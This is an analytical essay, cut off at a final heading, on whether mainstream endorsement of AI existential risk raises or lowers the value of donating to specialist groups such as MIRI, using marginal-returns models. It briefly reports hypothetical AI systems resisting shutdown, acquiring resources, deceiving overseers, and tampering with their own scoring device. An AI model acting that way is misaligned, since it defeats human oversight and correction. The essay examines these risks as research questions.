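# Does mainstream endorsement of AI existential risk raise or lower the value of specialist AI-risk organisations?

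## How the question arose in 2014 and 2015

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The best-known argument for taking it seriously comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagines that engineers build a system that matches human ability across most intellectual work, and that it soon becomes far more capable than any person. If the goal its designers gave it differs from what they really wanted, the system could pursue that goal very effectively at humanity's expense. His deliberately simple example is a factory system whose only aim is to make paperclips, and which converts the Earth into them. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by staff at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest early philanthropic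 funder in this area, stresses that the system could understand what people want and still cause harm by pursuing a flawed goal to the letter. It also calls the argument highly speculative. The argument assumes, among other things, that the system will behave as an agent, choosing actions by predicting their consequences and scoring those against a goal.

Until about 2014, almost nobody outside a few small non-profit institutes worked on existential risk from AI. Since then, prominent AI scientists, large laboratories and governments have said that they share the concern. It is unclear how this affects the case for supporting the institutes. They may have done their job, so that others with more money can take over, or their work may be worth more now that people are willing to use it. Donors began to press this question in 2015 because of the events of the preceding year.

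### The institutes

Specialist organisations, meaning those outside the AI developers that work mainly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from AI, were few and small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, formerly the Singularity Institute, had spent its earlier years mostly on conferences, writings about rationality and some forecasting. By 2014 it had turned to mathematical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had a wider scope, which included forecasting, strategy and other global dangers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to start CSER and also the Future of Life Institute, which opened in 2014 and soon helped to bring about mainstream endorsement of AI risk.

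MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each ran on about $1 million a year. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in June 2015, recalled in *An Astounding Year* (2015) that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment in the middle of 2014. That count is MIRI's own and depends on its view of what alignment research is.

A better-known description appeared in The Independent, where the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that "little serious research is devoted to these issues" outside non-profit institutes, and named the four above (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). They had a stake in the subject, since Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted in a Cambridge announcement. Still, the budgets and headcounts make their description hard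 to dispute.

Mainstream AI researchers, the academics and company staff who work on AI in general, had not entirely ignored the subject. Their American professional society, the AAAI, convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009. Its members were sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves in rapid succession, but they wanted more research on how complex systems might behave unexpectedly. MIRI's staff met similar scepticism when they submitted papers. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact*, from August 2015, reports that reviewers had more than once found a paper's results interesting but rejected it because the AI motivation seemed too strange.

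### From *Superintelligence* to the conference halls

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, set out the argument at length. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly recommended it or voiced similar worries. From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a meeting of about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Earlier discussions had mostly been among people who were already worried, but this meeting's organising committee included the founders of DeepMind and research directors from Google and Microsoft.

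The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covered much more than extinction. One three-hour session dealt with jobs and economic growth, another with the law on autonomous systems, and another with how and when human-level AI might arrive. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a session on whether the intelligence explosion was science or fiction.

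An open letter followed, and *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on 11 January. Its signatories came to include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three most prominent figures in deep learning, along with Russell, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and thousands of others. Musk gave $10 million for research grants along the same lines, and by July the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applications, according to *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015).

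The big AI conferences held sessions on the subject in the same year. In January the AAAI held its first workshop on AI and ethics, where MIRI presented a paper on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction or shutdown. In December the main machine-learning conference, then called NIPS, hosted a symposium on the social effects of machine learning, with a panel on long-term research. Andrew Critch, who had recently joined MIRI, was there. In Critch (2015), *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs*, he recalled that two years earlier colleagues would squint at him and ask whether a superintelligent machine wouldn't simply realise that harming people is wrong. Now, he wrote, more than half of those who asked about his work told him it sounded as if it would soon be really important. This is an anecdote from a fundraising appeal, and the people he spoke to may just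 have been polite, but it fits the rest of the record.

### What the signatories signed

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), had agreed to less than the headlines suggested. The letter is a few paragraphs long. Its signatories recommended research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and added that such systems must do what people want them to do. The letter does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", and a researcher who cared only about self-driving cars could have signed it in good faith.

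Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) went further in the longer document behind the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They first listed short-term work on employment, liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and software reliability, then turned to systems that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They explained that such a system could have reason to avoid being switched off, since a machine that is off cannot finish its task, and to acquire resources, which are useful for almost any task. Without claiming that such machines were likely, they argued that few researchers would confidently call the probability negligible, and that a non-negligible probability justifies a modest investment, much as the chance of a fire justifies home insurance. For the technical problems, they repeatedly cited MIRI's reports and Bostrom's book.

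Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure how far the letter's signatories saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control. Such support would have been a reason to take the problem more seriously. But Open Philanthropy also saw reason for concern if they had signed without engaging with the question, because the people best placed to examine the risk were then perhaps not examining it. This reasoning has some merit, but it leaves little room for the letter to have lowered anyone's concern, since only explicit disclaimers from the signatories would have done so.

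People also disagreed mildly about why the change had come. Soares thought early meetings, blogs and research by the specialists and their supporters could plausibly explain a good part of the momentum. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gave more weight to the technology. Although he was CSER's executive director and had every incentive to credit the institutes, he began with deep learning, and said that rapid progress on speech, images and robotics had made distant effects on society feel close. Both explanations can be true. But if the technology would have alarmed researchers within a year or two anyway, the specialists' contribution was to raise the alarm sooner and supply terms for discussing it, which is worth less than creating it.

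### Donors put the question

On 11 June 2015 Soares took questions on an online forum for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and time. One participant said that some of Musk's gift would presumably go to MIRI, so the marginal value of small donations had fallen. The participant asked how Soares planned to keep small donors interested, and suggested that MIRI might be able to rely on a few large donors instead.

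Two more people challenged MIRI that summer. Maxwell Fritz, a quantitative trader, accepted that AI was a real concern but had no idea whether MIRI were the right people to work on it. MIRI's appeals quoted famous people who worried about AI, and Fritz wanted to know whether those people believed in MIRI. He also asked why MIRI didn't already have more than enough money if rich people and experts were so convinced. Tristan Tager, a graduate student in mathematics, asked what MIRI would do that Google wouldn't. Google had money, excellent programmers and products that used AI, and it had recently bought several AI companies and formed an ethics board.

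Open Philanthropy, which had far more money to give, faced the same question. In a 2015 update on global catastrophic risks, it described the Puerto Rico conference as a major update to its views and the cause as highly important. It did not know how to judge the cause's "crowdedness", or what giving opportunities would remain after Musk's commitment. A few months later it had a partial answer. It was very pleased with the quality of the applications to Musk's grants programme, as it explained in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), and it added its own money.

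These exchanges rely on three ideas, which the example of a footbridge can illustrate. Two volunteers have repaired the bridge every weekend for years while everybody else ignored it. The bridge is *neglected*, meaning that it receives few resources, so a third volunteer will probably find rotten planks to replace. If fifty neighbours then turn up with tools, the next volunteer may end up repainting a handrail. This is a fall in *marginal value*, the good that one more volunteer does given everything the others are already doing. The first two volunteers deserve as much credit as before, but nobody can tell from their past usefulness whether to join them.

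The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the person in question. If a volunteer replaces a plank in a bridge on Sunday, and the council's carpenter was coming to do it on Monday, the volunteer has provided one day of safe crossing. The volunteer would be wrong to claim credit for the bridge being safe over the following years.

Donors often use neglectedness as a rough guide to marginal value, and it usually works fairly well. But it can fail when a cause attracts people who have resources but lack the skills to use them, because their arrival makes those who have the skills more useful.

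Soares reasoned this way in his June replies, though not always in these words. He said that MIRI had sent a number of donors to the Future of Humanity Institute the year before because the institute had a much larger funding gap. MIRI thought the next dollar would do more there, not that its own work was worse. He also conceded that in June MIRI was short of suitable researchers rather than money. He expected this to reverse by the end of the year as new people arrived, and he expected small donors to keep mattering because MIRI would be spending faster and could not yet rely on large grants alone.

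MIRI replied to Fritz that large donors are slow and that the funding gap was shrinking. This was a reasonable reply in August 2015, and also a convenient one. A shortfall a few months after Puerto Rico could have come from slow donors, or from experts who believed in the problem but had doubts about MIRI. That summer's appeal became the biggest MIRI had run, with 263 donors according to Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*. This is consistent with donors having been slow, but it doesn't show what the experts thought. MIRI's answer to Tager relied on the claim that it did research which industry and academia were not doing.

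### What endorsement brings with it

Endorsement here means public or surveyed agreement that existential risk from AI deserves serious attention. People can endorse that view without funding or doing any work on the problem. Belief, money, labour and the adoption of results are worth considering separately, because they arrived in very unequal amounts in 2015 and affect a specialist organisation in different ways.

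**Belief** in the risk grew fastest. Belief alone doesn't make a problem less neglected, since a professor who becomes worried may well keep teaching the same course. But it changes which work is worth doing. Raising the alarm becomes less valuable once the intended audience is already alarmed, while technical work becomes easier to publish. MIRI reported that publishing had become much easier for papers dealing openly with alignment.

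Most of Musk's money went to university researchers rather than specialist organisations, and MIRI's share was nowhere near enough to close its funding gap. The effect on MIRI therefore depended largely on what the other recipients did. Critch worried that funds labelled "AI safety" could pay for research that was going to happen anyway, because academics, he argued, tend to decide what they want to study and then fit the plan to whatever grant is available. If he was right, spending totals would make the field look crowded when little had changed. He named no such grant, however, and he found much of the funded work heartening.

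The effect of new researchers on a specialist organisation depends on where they work. Recruits who wanted to join MIRI made additional funding more useful to it, because in June it had more money than people to hire. Researchers who took up the same problems elsewhere might make that funding less useful by solving them first. Soares expected many newcomers once the grants began, but he knew of nobody outside MIRI who was working towards a theory of highly reliable agents, the part he thought mattered most.

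**Adoption of results** means that other researchers use what the specialists have found. The citations in the research priorities document are an early example. Adoption makes each new result more valuable because other researchers are ready to use it, and it may eventually let outsiders continue the work without the specialists. Critch thought outsiders could not do so yet, because the field had adopted MIRI's conclusions but not its habit of asking how a proposed safety solution might break, and so was not finding new problems. He thought some mainstream researchers would probably learn to do this within five years, and he argued for funding MIRI so that those years would not be lost.

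## Theory: when other people's work makes a specialist less valuable

The person who told Soares in 2015 that Musk's gift had made small donations less valuable was relying on diminishing returns. Hardly anyone disputes that people who start working on a problem later tend to do less good, because the most useful work has often been done already. People disagree about how fast returns fall and how much of the newcomers' work a specialist organisation would otherwise have done.

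### Logarithmic returns

Effective altruists often take their estimate of how quickly returns diminish from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the specialist institutes. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) began with a single research problem when nobody knows whether it will take $10,000 or $10 million to solve. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, every doubling of the money spent adds about the same chance of success.

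Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, extended the idea to whole fields. Imagine a field with many unsolved problems, some needing $10,000 of work, some $100,000 and some $1 million, with a similar number at each level. Suppose also that hard problems are no more beneficial on average than easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest will finish the $10,000 problems and move on to the $100,000 ones, where the same total benefit costs ten times as much. Each doubling of total spending therefore brings roughly the same benefit. If *x* is everything spent on the field so far and *B* is the benefit, then

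*B* = *k* log(*x*) + a constant,

where *k* stands for how much good the field's problems have to offer. The slope of this curve is *k*/*x*, and that is what the next dollar is worth. When total spending rises tenfold, the next dollar does a tenth as much good.

Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt therefore used a spreadsheet to test the opposite extreme, in which equal effort goes into 100 problems at once. The problems were equally beneficial, and each was 5% harder than the last. The formula predicts that a unit of work is worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200, and in the spreadsheet it was worth about a quarter as much. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value fell by a factor of 1.4 rather than the predicted 2, but with 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He was inclined to discount the gap because it arose from the supply of problems running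 down, and new questions tend to arise as real fields grow.

The historical evidence is suggestive but limited. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued for the same law in 1978 because scientists had made first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt added that the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has stayed roughly level while budgets have grown exponentially. He accepted that this may not be entirely because researchers found the easy drugs first. Tighter regulation, for instance, could produce the same pattern.

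A more serious difficulty is that, by Cotton-Barratt's own account, the law works worst at the very beginning and end of a field, and returns at the beginning may be higher than it predicts. He cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in young ones. Under a square-root rule, tenfold growth cuts the value of the next dollar to about a third, rather than the tenth implied by the logarithmic rule. Cotton-Barratt noted that a count of good researchers is a poor measure of progress, so the study doesn't establish the square-root rule either. But research on AI risk was very young in 2015, and donors who applied the logarithmic rule to it may have overestimated how much growth reduced the value of further funding.

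### A worked example

In this invented example, specialist organisations have spent a total of $2 million on a problem and newcomers have spent $3 million. The newcomers' total then rises to $48 million, while the specialists' stays at $2 million.

If the newcomers' work fully substitutes for the specialists', every dollar counts towards the same *x*. Total spending rises from $5 million to $50 million, and the value of the next specialist dollar falls from *k*/5 to *k*/50, a tenth of what it was. If only a quarter of the newcomers' work is a substitute, the relevant total rises from $2.75 million to $14 million, and the dollar keeps about a fifth of its value. If none of their work is a substitute, the dollar's value doesn't change.

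| Share of newcomers' work that substitutes | Next specialist dollar before | Next specialist dollar after | Value kept | Value kept under a square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | *k*/5 | *k*/50 | 10% | 32% |
| A quarter | *k*/2.75 | *k*/14 | 20% | 44% |
| A tenth | *k*/2.3 | *k*/6.8 | 34% | 58% |
| None | *k*/2 | *k*/2 | 100% | 100% |

In the row for a tenth, 90% of what the newcomers do is irrelevant to the specialist's work, but the specialist's next dollar still loses two thirds of its value. When the newcomers are much bigger than the specialists, even a small overlap has a large effect.

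Newcomers can also make specialist work more useful, in which case the two are complements. A method for detecting deceptive behaviour in AI systems is worth more when many engineers are willing to install it. Economists often describe such cases by multiplying the inputs together. Let *x*₁ be the newcomers' spending and *x*₂ the specialists', and suppose that

*B* = *x*₁^0.4 × *x*₂^0.3.

The next specialist dollar is then worth 0.3 × *x*₁^0.4 / *x*₂^0.7. If the newcomers' spending rises tenfold, this value grows by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. The sixteenfold rise in the example would roughly triple it. The exponents, like the dollar figures, are invented, and other exponents would give other multiples. Here too, the value of the next specialist dollar falls as specialists' own spending grows. If their spending rose to about 3.7 times its old level, it would cancel the gain from a tenfold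 rise in the newcomers' spending.

The same arrival of newcomers can more than double the value of a dollar of specialist spending or cut it by 90%, and nobody can tell which from the spending totals alone. Most of the disagreement is about how much the newcomers' work overlaps with the specialists'.

The value of work done now also depends partly on what others do later. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if researchers don't do a piece of work now, someone will probably do it later, so the value of doing it now is the extra progress the field has made at each later date. With AI risk, much of the benefit depends on what people know by the time somebody builds a dangerous system. The *x* that matters is therefore everything spent by that day, including by people who have not yet entered the field. A donor in 2015 could see that the field was nearly empty, but also had to guess who would enter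 it later.

### Will ordinary researchers fix the problem anyway?

The strongest case for high overlap comes from people inside the specialist field. In August 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, spoke to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he imagined that the AI safety field vanished but its existing results remained, along with the conscientious AI researchers it had never influenced. "I think then we're still fine," he said, "because people will notice failures and correct them." He put the chance of this at about 90%.

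Shah expected AI systems to improve gradually, so weaker systems would fail in smaller ways, and researchers would learn from those failures, before any system could cause extinction. He found it hard to imagine an AI system deceiving humanity to the point of extinction when no earlier system had been caught trying. Developers would have strong reason to take such a failure seriously, since extinction would kill them too. He also expected more capable systems to be easier to understand, because they would come to use human concepts, though he called this argument sketchier.

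Shah's example was fairness. Somebody noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was the right decision because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example only partly supports him. Researchers did respond to a visible fault without any push from the specialist institutes, but it would be bad if companies also kept using a system while researchers worked on a fault that could kill people.

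Others shared the general outlook. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports on conversations with Shah and four other relative optimists, who tended to expect gradual progress, with people fixing problems as they found them. Bergal was struck by how little of their reasoning was technical. Economists or sociologists might be better placed to say whether engineers repair a broken system properly or patch it and carry on. The conclusion that matters most to donors came from one of the five, the economist Robin Hanson. According to Shah's summary in his newsletter, Hanson thought that perhaps a hundred people should monitor the problem, and that most effort beyond that would be wasted until there was a concrete design to work on.

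Hanson's conclusion doesn't follow from Shah's 90%, because a 10% chance of extinction is enormous and reducing it even slightly would do a great deal of good. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and another of the optimists, thought that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could cut the loss to 5% because the subject was so neglected.

Shah gave similar figures in the discussion under Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. He guessed that the risk was 1 in 10 with no action from longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future and who made up much of the specialist field. He guessed it might be 1 in 20 with the action he expected from them, and 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 if they put in far more effort than that. The expected effort would therefore remove five percentage points of risk, and the much greater effort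 only one or two more. These guesses imply diminishing returns, but Shah warned that he had more or less made the numbers up. They cover only AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, not misuse or other dangers.

### Objections to the optimists

Shah's argument depends on researchers fixing the cause of a failure and not just its symptoms. One reader of Shah's newsletter doubted that they would, citing image-generation software. Researchers had long judged such software by how well it accounted for the full range of real pictures. Then a new technique produced very convincing images but left out whole classes of them, and the field largely dropped the old measure. Shah replied that researchers behave like this when the results don't immediately matter, since someone who wants a few attractive pictures may not care about the missing ones. He would have been more worried by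 a quick fix that did real damage outside the laboratory.

This is a fair answer about pictures, but people have to recognise the damage and trace it to the right cause before they change their habits. Another researcher told Shah that people might notice an AI system deceiving them and wrongly believe they had fixed it. A cleverer system would also be harder to check. Shah hoped that after a few failures people would expect more failures, and that shareholders, governments and colleagues would restrain any leader of a large project who was inclined to take risks. He accepted that this did not rule the scenario out.

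Another objection was that average caution isn't enough if one careless group can build something disastrous. A participant in the same newsletter discussion replied that this assumes a sudden jump in capability, in which the first dangerous system leaves everyone else no time to respond. Shah agreed that the objection was stronger in that case. In the interview he had put the chance of doom at around 70% if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, though he said he hardly knew what to think about such a world. The case for high overlap is therefore much weaker for a donor who takes sudden jumps seriously.

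The economic objection is harder to dismiss. Extinction would harm everybody, including people not yet born, but a company or country that takes a risk with AI bears only a small part of the expected loss. Self-interest will therefore produce some caution, but much less than would be best for humanity. Even Shah, the best-known proponent of the view that ordinary researchers would probably cope, agreed that self-interest would produce too little caution, and added "that's exactly why I work on AI alignment".

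Adam Gleave, another of Bergal's optimists, had similarly mixed views. He said many AI researchers thought it premature to work on these problems when hundreds of times more people would naturally do so later. He expected the AI community to try to solve them eventually. But he found the field too fond of flashy results, and he didn't trust it to prioritise reliable systems, as aeronautical engineering does, until outside or commercial pressure forced it to. He concluded that people working early should ask what would help the larger number who came later. On this view, a specialist can choose to complement later work by laying foundations and leaving alone whatever the later arrivals will do for themselves.

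Some specialists see changing ordinary researchers' habits as part of their job. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on 17 interviews with AI safety experts. In the section *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, six respondents stressed spreading a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers. The worry was that people developing a new technology largely ignore safety by default. One respondent predicted that developers would liken AI to other technologies, such as early aeroplanes, which crashed. People who work on safety have an obvious interest in believing that others would neglect it. But if they are even partly right, some of the ordinary researchers who fix problems in future will do so because specialists persuaded or equipped them, and a donor can't assume that work would have happened anyway.

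Shah's later career is a limited test of the argument. He went on to work at Google DeepMind. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, an interview for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he disagreed with most machine-learning researchers, who think that training a system on a sensible reward is enough to get a good outcome. By December 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him again, he led the company's safety team for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He still did not expect catastrophic misalignment by default. He thought that company safety teams were probably the biggest influence on whether AI systems were technically safe, which is roughly what someone who expected high overlap in 2019 would have predicted.

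But DeepMind was founded partly out of concern about safety, and the head of its safety team had trained at a specialist research centre, so it is hard to count the team as something the AI industry would have produced without specialists. Shah also told Wiblin that his team had plenty of ideas but too few people to carry them out. He reckoned that there were perhaps a hundred requirements to satisfy, and each change to a model can upset something else, so the company could make only a few safety improvements at a time. An outside group that offers one more idea may therefore not achieve much. Yet Shah had been considerably influenced by work from Redwood Research, a non-profit, on how to judge safeguards against AI systems that might be working against their users.

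### Neglectedness, importance and use

Effective altruists later debated whether AI safety was still neglected. One participant in an online discussion estimated, from conversations with researchers, that fewer than 50 people were doing promising work on existential safety and fewer than 200 were thinking about AI safety full-time. Another said it depended on the comparison, because AI safety was far less neglected than it had been but far more neglected than cancer or climate change.

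A third contribution was more useful because it showed why the label matters less than people tend to assume. Suppose that AI safety is ten times as large a problem as the risk of engineered pandemics, and that returns are logarithmic in both. The next dollar in each field is then worth *k*/*x*, where *k* is the size of the problem and *x* is the amount already spent on it. AI safety could therefore become much less neglected and still be the better place to give, until spending on it reached ten times the spending on engineered pandemics.

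Donors often assess a problem by combining its importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* connects Cotton-Barratt's formulas to this three-part method, which GiveWell and 80,000 Hours have used. In the simple formula, *x* measures how crowded a field is, and *k* covers everything else. Endorsement by leading AI scientists can affect both *x* and *k*.

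Scientists' endorsement can raise a donor's estimate of *k* by making the danger seem more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it raises a donor's estimate of the chance that the problem is real from 2% to 10%. The donor's estimate of *k* then rises fivefold. Even if the newcomers are full substitutes and *x* has risen tenfold, the next dollar now looks half as valuable as before, rather than a tenth. For a donor who was already convinced, *k* doesn't rise, so the value of the next dollar does fall to a tenth. Many of MIRI's early supporters were presumably in that position. The endorsement also raises the estimated value of all work on AI risk, so it may be a reason to give to AI safety instead of another cause without being a reason to choose MIRI over a university laboratory.

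Endorsement may also make developers more likely to use specialists' findings. If the chance that developers adopt a useful finding rises from one in ten to one in two, the finding's expected value rises fivefold. This changes what the work achieves, not just what a donor believes about it, so the convinced donor gains from it as well. But it applies only to findings that developers want, so a specialist whose work remains too abstract for them to use gains nothing.

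### Cotton-Barratt's case for giving to MIRI

Cotton-Barratt gave money to MIRI for the first time at the end of 2016. One of his main reasons was the growth of the field, which might have been expected to make him lose interest in MIRI.

Two or three years earlier, he had thought the urgent task was to connect AI safety with mainstream AI research and build an academic field. MIRI was badly suited to that, and he thought its abstract work could wait, though it might turn out to be important. The main change by 2016 was that other people were quickly building the field. His opinion of MIRI's approach had changed only a little, although he thought the organisation had become better at explaining itself and that Open Philanthropy's review of its output had been partly unfair.

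He was not convinced that MIRI's research agenda, or anyone else's, would solve the problem, so he argued that the field should pursue several agendas and give each of them solid foundations. MIRI's kind of work now seemed likely to make up a much smaller share of the total than before, so adding to it had become relatively more valuable. He also expected companies and other funders to pay for work on short-term problems as AI improved, so charitable money could make the most difference in long-term work.

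His other main argument was that the new projects had trouble finding and hiring suitable people, so more money would not soon produce much more work. MIRI had been developing a supply of recruits and had just missed its fundraising target, so more money there would probably lead to more research within a year. He thought this might favour MIRI over other technical safety work by a factor of 5 to 20 for someone allocating money rather than labour. He was very unsure of the figure, and called the consideration significant but not overwhelming.

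He listed ways he could be wrong. Donations might do more good at groups that trained and recruited researchers. They might also do more good outside AI safety, given how much money the field had received. MIRI might hire people who would otherwise have worked on something more important. He also disclosed that he knew several of its staff.

The funding argument is sound for the year he made it. Eighteen months earlier, Soares had said that MIRI was short of researchers rather than money and that he expected this to reverse, as it apparently did. It could reverse again. A missed fundraising target is also ambiguous evidence, because donors may have had good reasons not to give. And if a large funder would have covered the shortfall, a small donor's gift only saved that funder some money.

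The argument about shares is more general, but it is easier to misuse, because a relative gain doesn't show that the specialists have become more useful. Suppose the formula applies separately to MIRI's agenda and the newcomers', with no overlap. In the invented example, the newcomers' spending rises sixteenfold and the value of their next dollar falls to a sixteenth of what it was, while the value of the specialists' next dollar stays at *k*/2. The specialists' dollar does as much good as before, but it is now sixteen times better *relative* to the newcomers' than it was. That may settle where to give for someone who has already decided to give to AI safety.

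The argument about shares also needs *k* to be more than trivial. An institute that tried to make AI safe through numerology would have a tiny and shrinking share of the field, but its next dollar would still be worth nothing. Cotton-Barratt had reasons to think better of MIRI. He knew its researchers, had read some of their work, and at least once had come round to an idea of theirs that he had earlier thought irrelevant. The argument depends on such reasons to believe in the agenda.

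Even a good agenda with methods of its own can lose value if other people reach the same goal by another route. Suppose that the mainstream approach and the specialists' approach succeed or fail independently, and that success by either would be enough. If the mainstream approach has a 50% chance of working, each percentage point the specialists add to their own chance of success raises the chance that things go well by only half a point, because half the time the mainstream approach would have worked anyway. If the mainstream approach has a 90% chance, as Shah's estimate would roughly imply, the gain is a tenth of a point.

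## Theory: what specialists may do that newcomers do not

Newcomers make specialist work less valuable only to the extent that they do what the specialists would have done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, originally did not expect such overlap. In October 2013 he discussed MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, later the head of Open Philanthropy, who thought it was bad. Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI risk on its own and that he did not particularly expect that to change, so the mission was "just go do it" (Open Philanthropy, *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2014).

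By 2015 other people had started working on AI risk. MIRI's supporters then had to explain what those people would leave undone, and donors have kept asking. A decade after Maxwell Fritz's question, someone in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* again asked why a rational funder would pick MIRI over the other groups now in the field.

### Problems that nobody can solve even in principle

Asked in August 2015 what MIRI would do that Google wouldn't, Soares replied on MIRI's behalf by dividing the open problems of computer science into two classes. Practical problems (Class 1) are ones that researchers know how to solve in principle, but not with a realistic amount of computing power. Nobody could solve foundational problems (Class 2) even with unlimited computing power, because nobody knows what program to write.

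Chess was once a foundational problem. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from one another. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine could not play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by searching through the possible moves and replies. No real computer could finish that search, so the remaining problem was practical. Engineers took more than four decades to build a machine that beat the world champion.

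Soares told this story in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) and gave an example of a problem that was still foundational. In the example, a computer the size of Jupiter is connected to the internet and to robotic factories, and its only task is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and the computer has all the power it needs. Soares claimed that even so, nobody knew how to write the program.

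Researchers did know, in outline, how to write a program that earns the highest possible score in a game. The program considers every explanation, up to some limit of complexity, of how its actions lead to scores. It discards those that contradict its observations, then picks the actions that the remaining explanations predict will score best, giving simpler explanations more weight. It never examines the contents of an explanation, because it needs only a predicted score from each one.

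But no score for diamond exists in nature. The program would need a picture of the world that it could inspect to find and count the carbon atoms. It would also have to keep counting correctly after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. If somebody attached a scoring device instead, the surest way to a high score would probably be to break the device open and change the reading.

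Soares expected newcomers to leave such problems alone. AI researchers had embarrassed themselves by promising too much, so they preferred goals they could reach within a few years. Companies were good at practical problems, and academics usually extended an existing theory instead of looking for a new one. People in industry told him they weren't working on MIRI's questions and asked him to let them know if he found answers.

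That reply is evidence of low overlap, but it was easy to give. Soares reported that people were just as likely to say the tools could not be built, or to ask why anyone needed them. MIRI had also chosen its problems partly because ordinary AI research seemed unlikely to solve them, so low overlap was to be expected, and donors still had to judge whether the problems mattered.

Soares thought theory was needed because testing alone can mislead. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an automated search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. One of the designs instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves. A search much smarter than people could find stranger solutions, so Soares wanted a theory of why it should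 produce only acceptable ones. He expected such a theory to be useful whatever kind of AI people eventually built. He noted that Turing and Church had worked out the theory of computation before there were computers to apply it to.

These are cases in which theory succeeded, and a fair test would also count the theories that nobody used. The grantmaker who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work looked for precedents in 2017 and found no case in which a complete theoretical description of reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. The grantmaker agreed with MIRI that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But few AI researchers, including the outside reviewers of MIRI's papers, saw much promise in MIRI's theory, and training systems on human examples of good reasoning seemed more promising.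 The grantmaker put the chance that the theory would be very helpful at about 10%. That could still justify a grant when the danger is extinction, but it is far from the view of MIRI's leaders, who thought catastrophe very likely without such a theory.

Language models strengthened the objection. *AI Alignment is the Default* credits the early theorists with seeing the basic problem, that an AI system may do things people don't want, but faults them for picturing a single block of code that acted as an agent and for not anticipating machine learning. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) makes a related point about later specialist theory, arguing that progress on alignment will probably come from experiments and crude tricks, as almost all progress in deep learning has. In *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an early 2026 news article in Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher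 who once worked at Redwood Research, adds that models trained on human writing come to understand human values "fairly innately", without anyone first having to define those values mathematically.

Of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, nine thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, and two criticised MIRI's idealised models of agents. No one from MIRI was available for interview. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic, defended MIRI's approach. He said theory was the best anyone could do when MIRI did much of this work, because there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but that the best work was now all empirical. If he is right, MIRI made a sensible choice in 2015, but Soares's distinction is now a weaker reason to fund specialists, because companies are best equipped to experiment on large models.

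### Looking for faults

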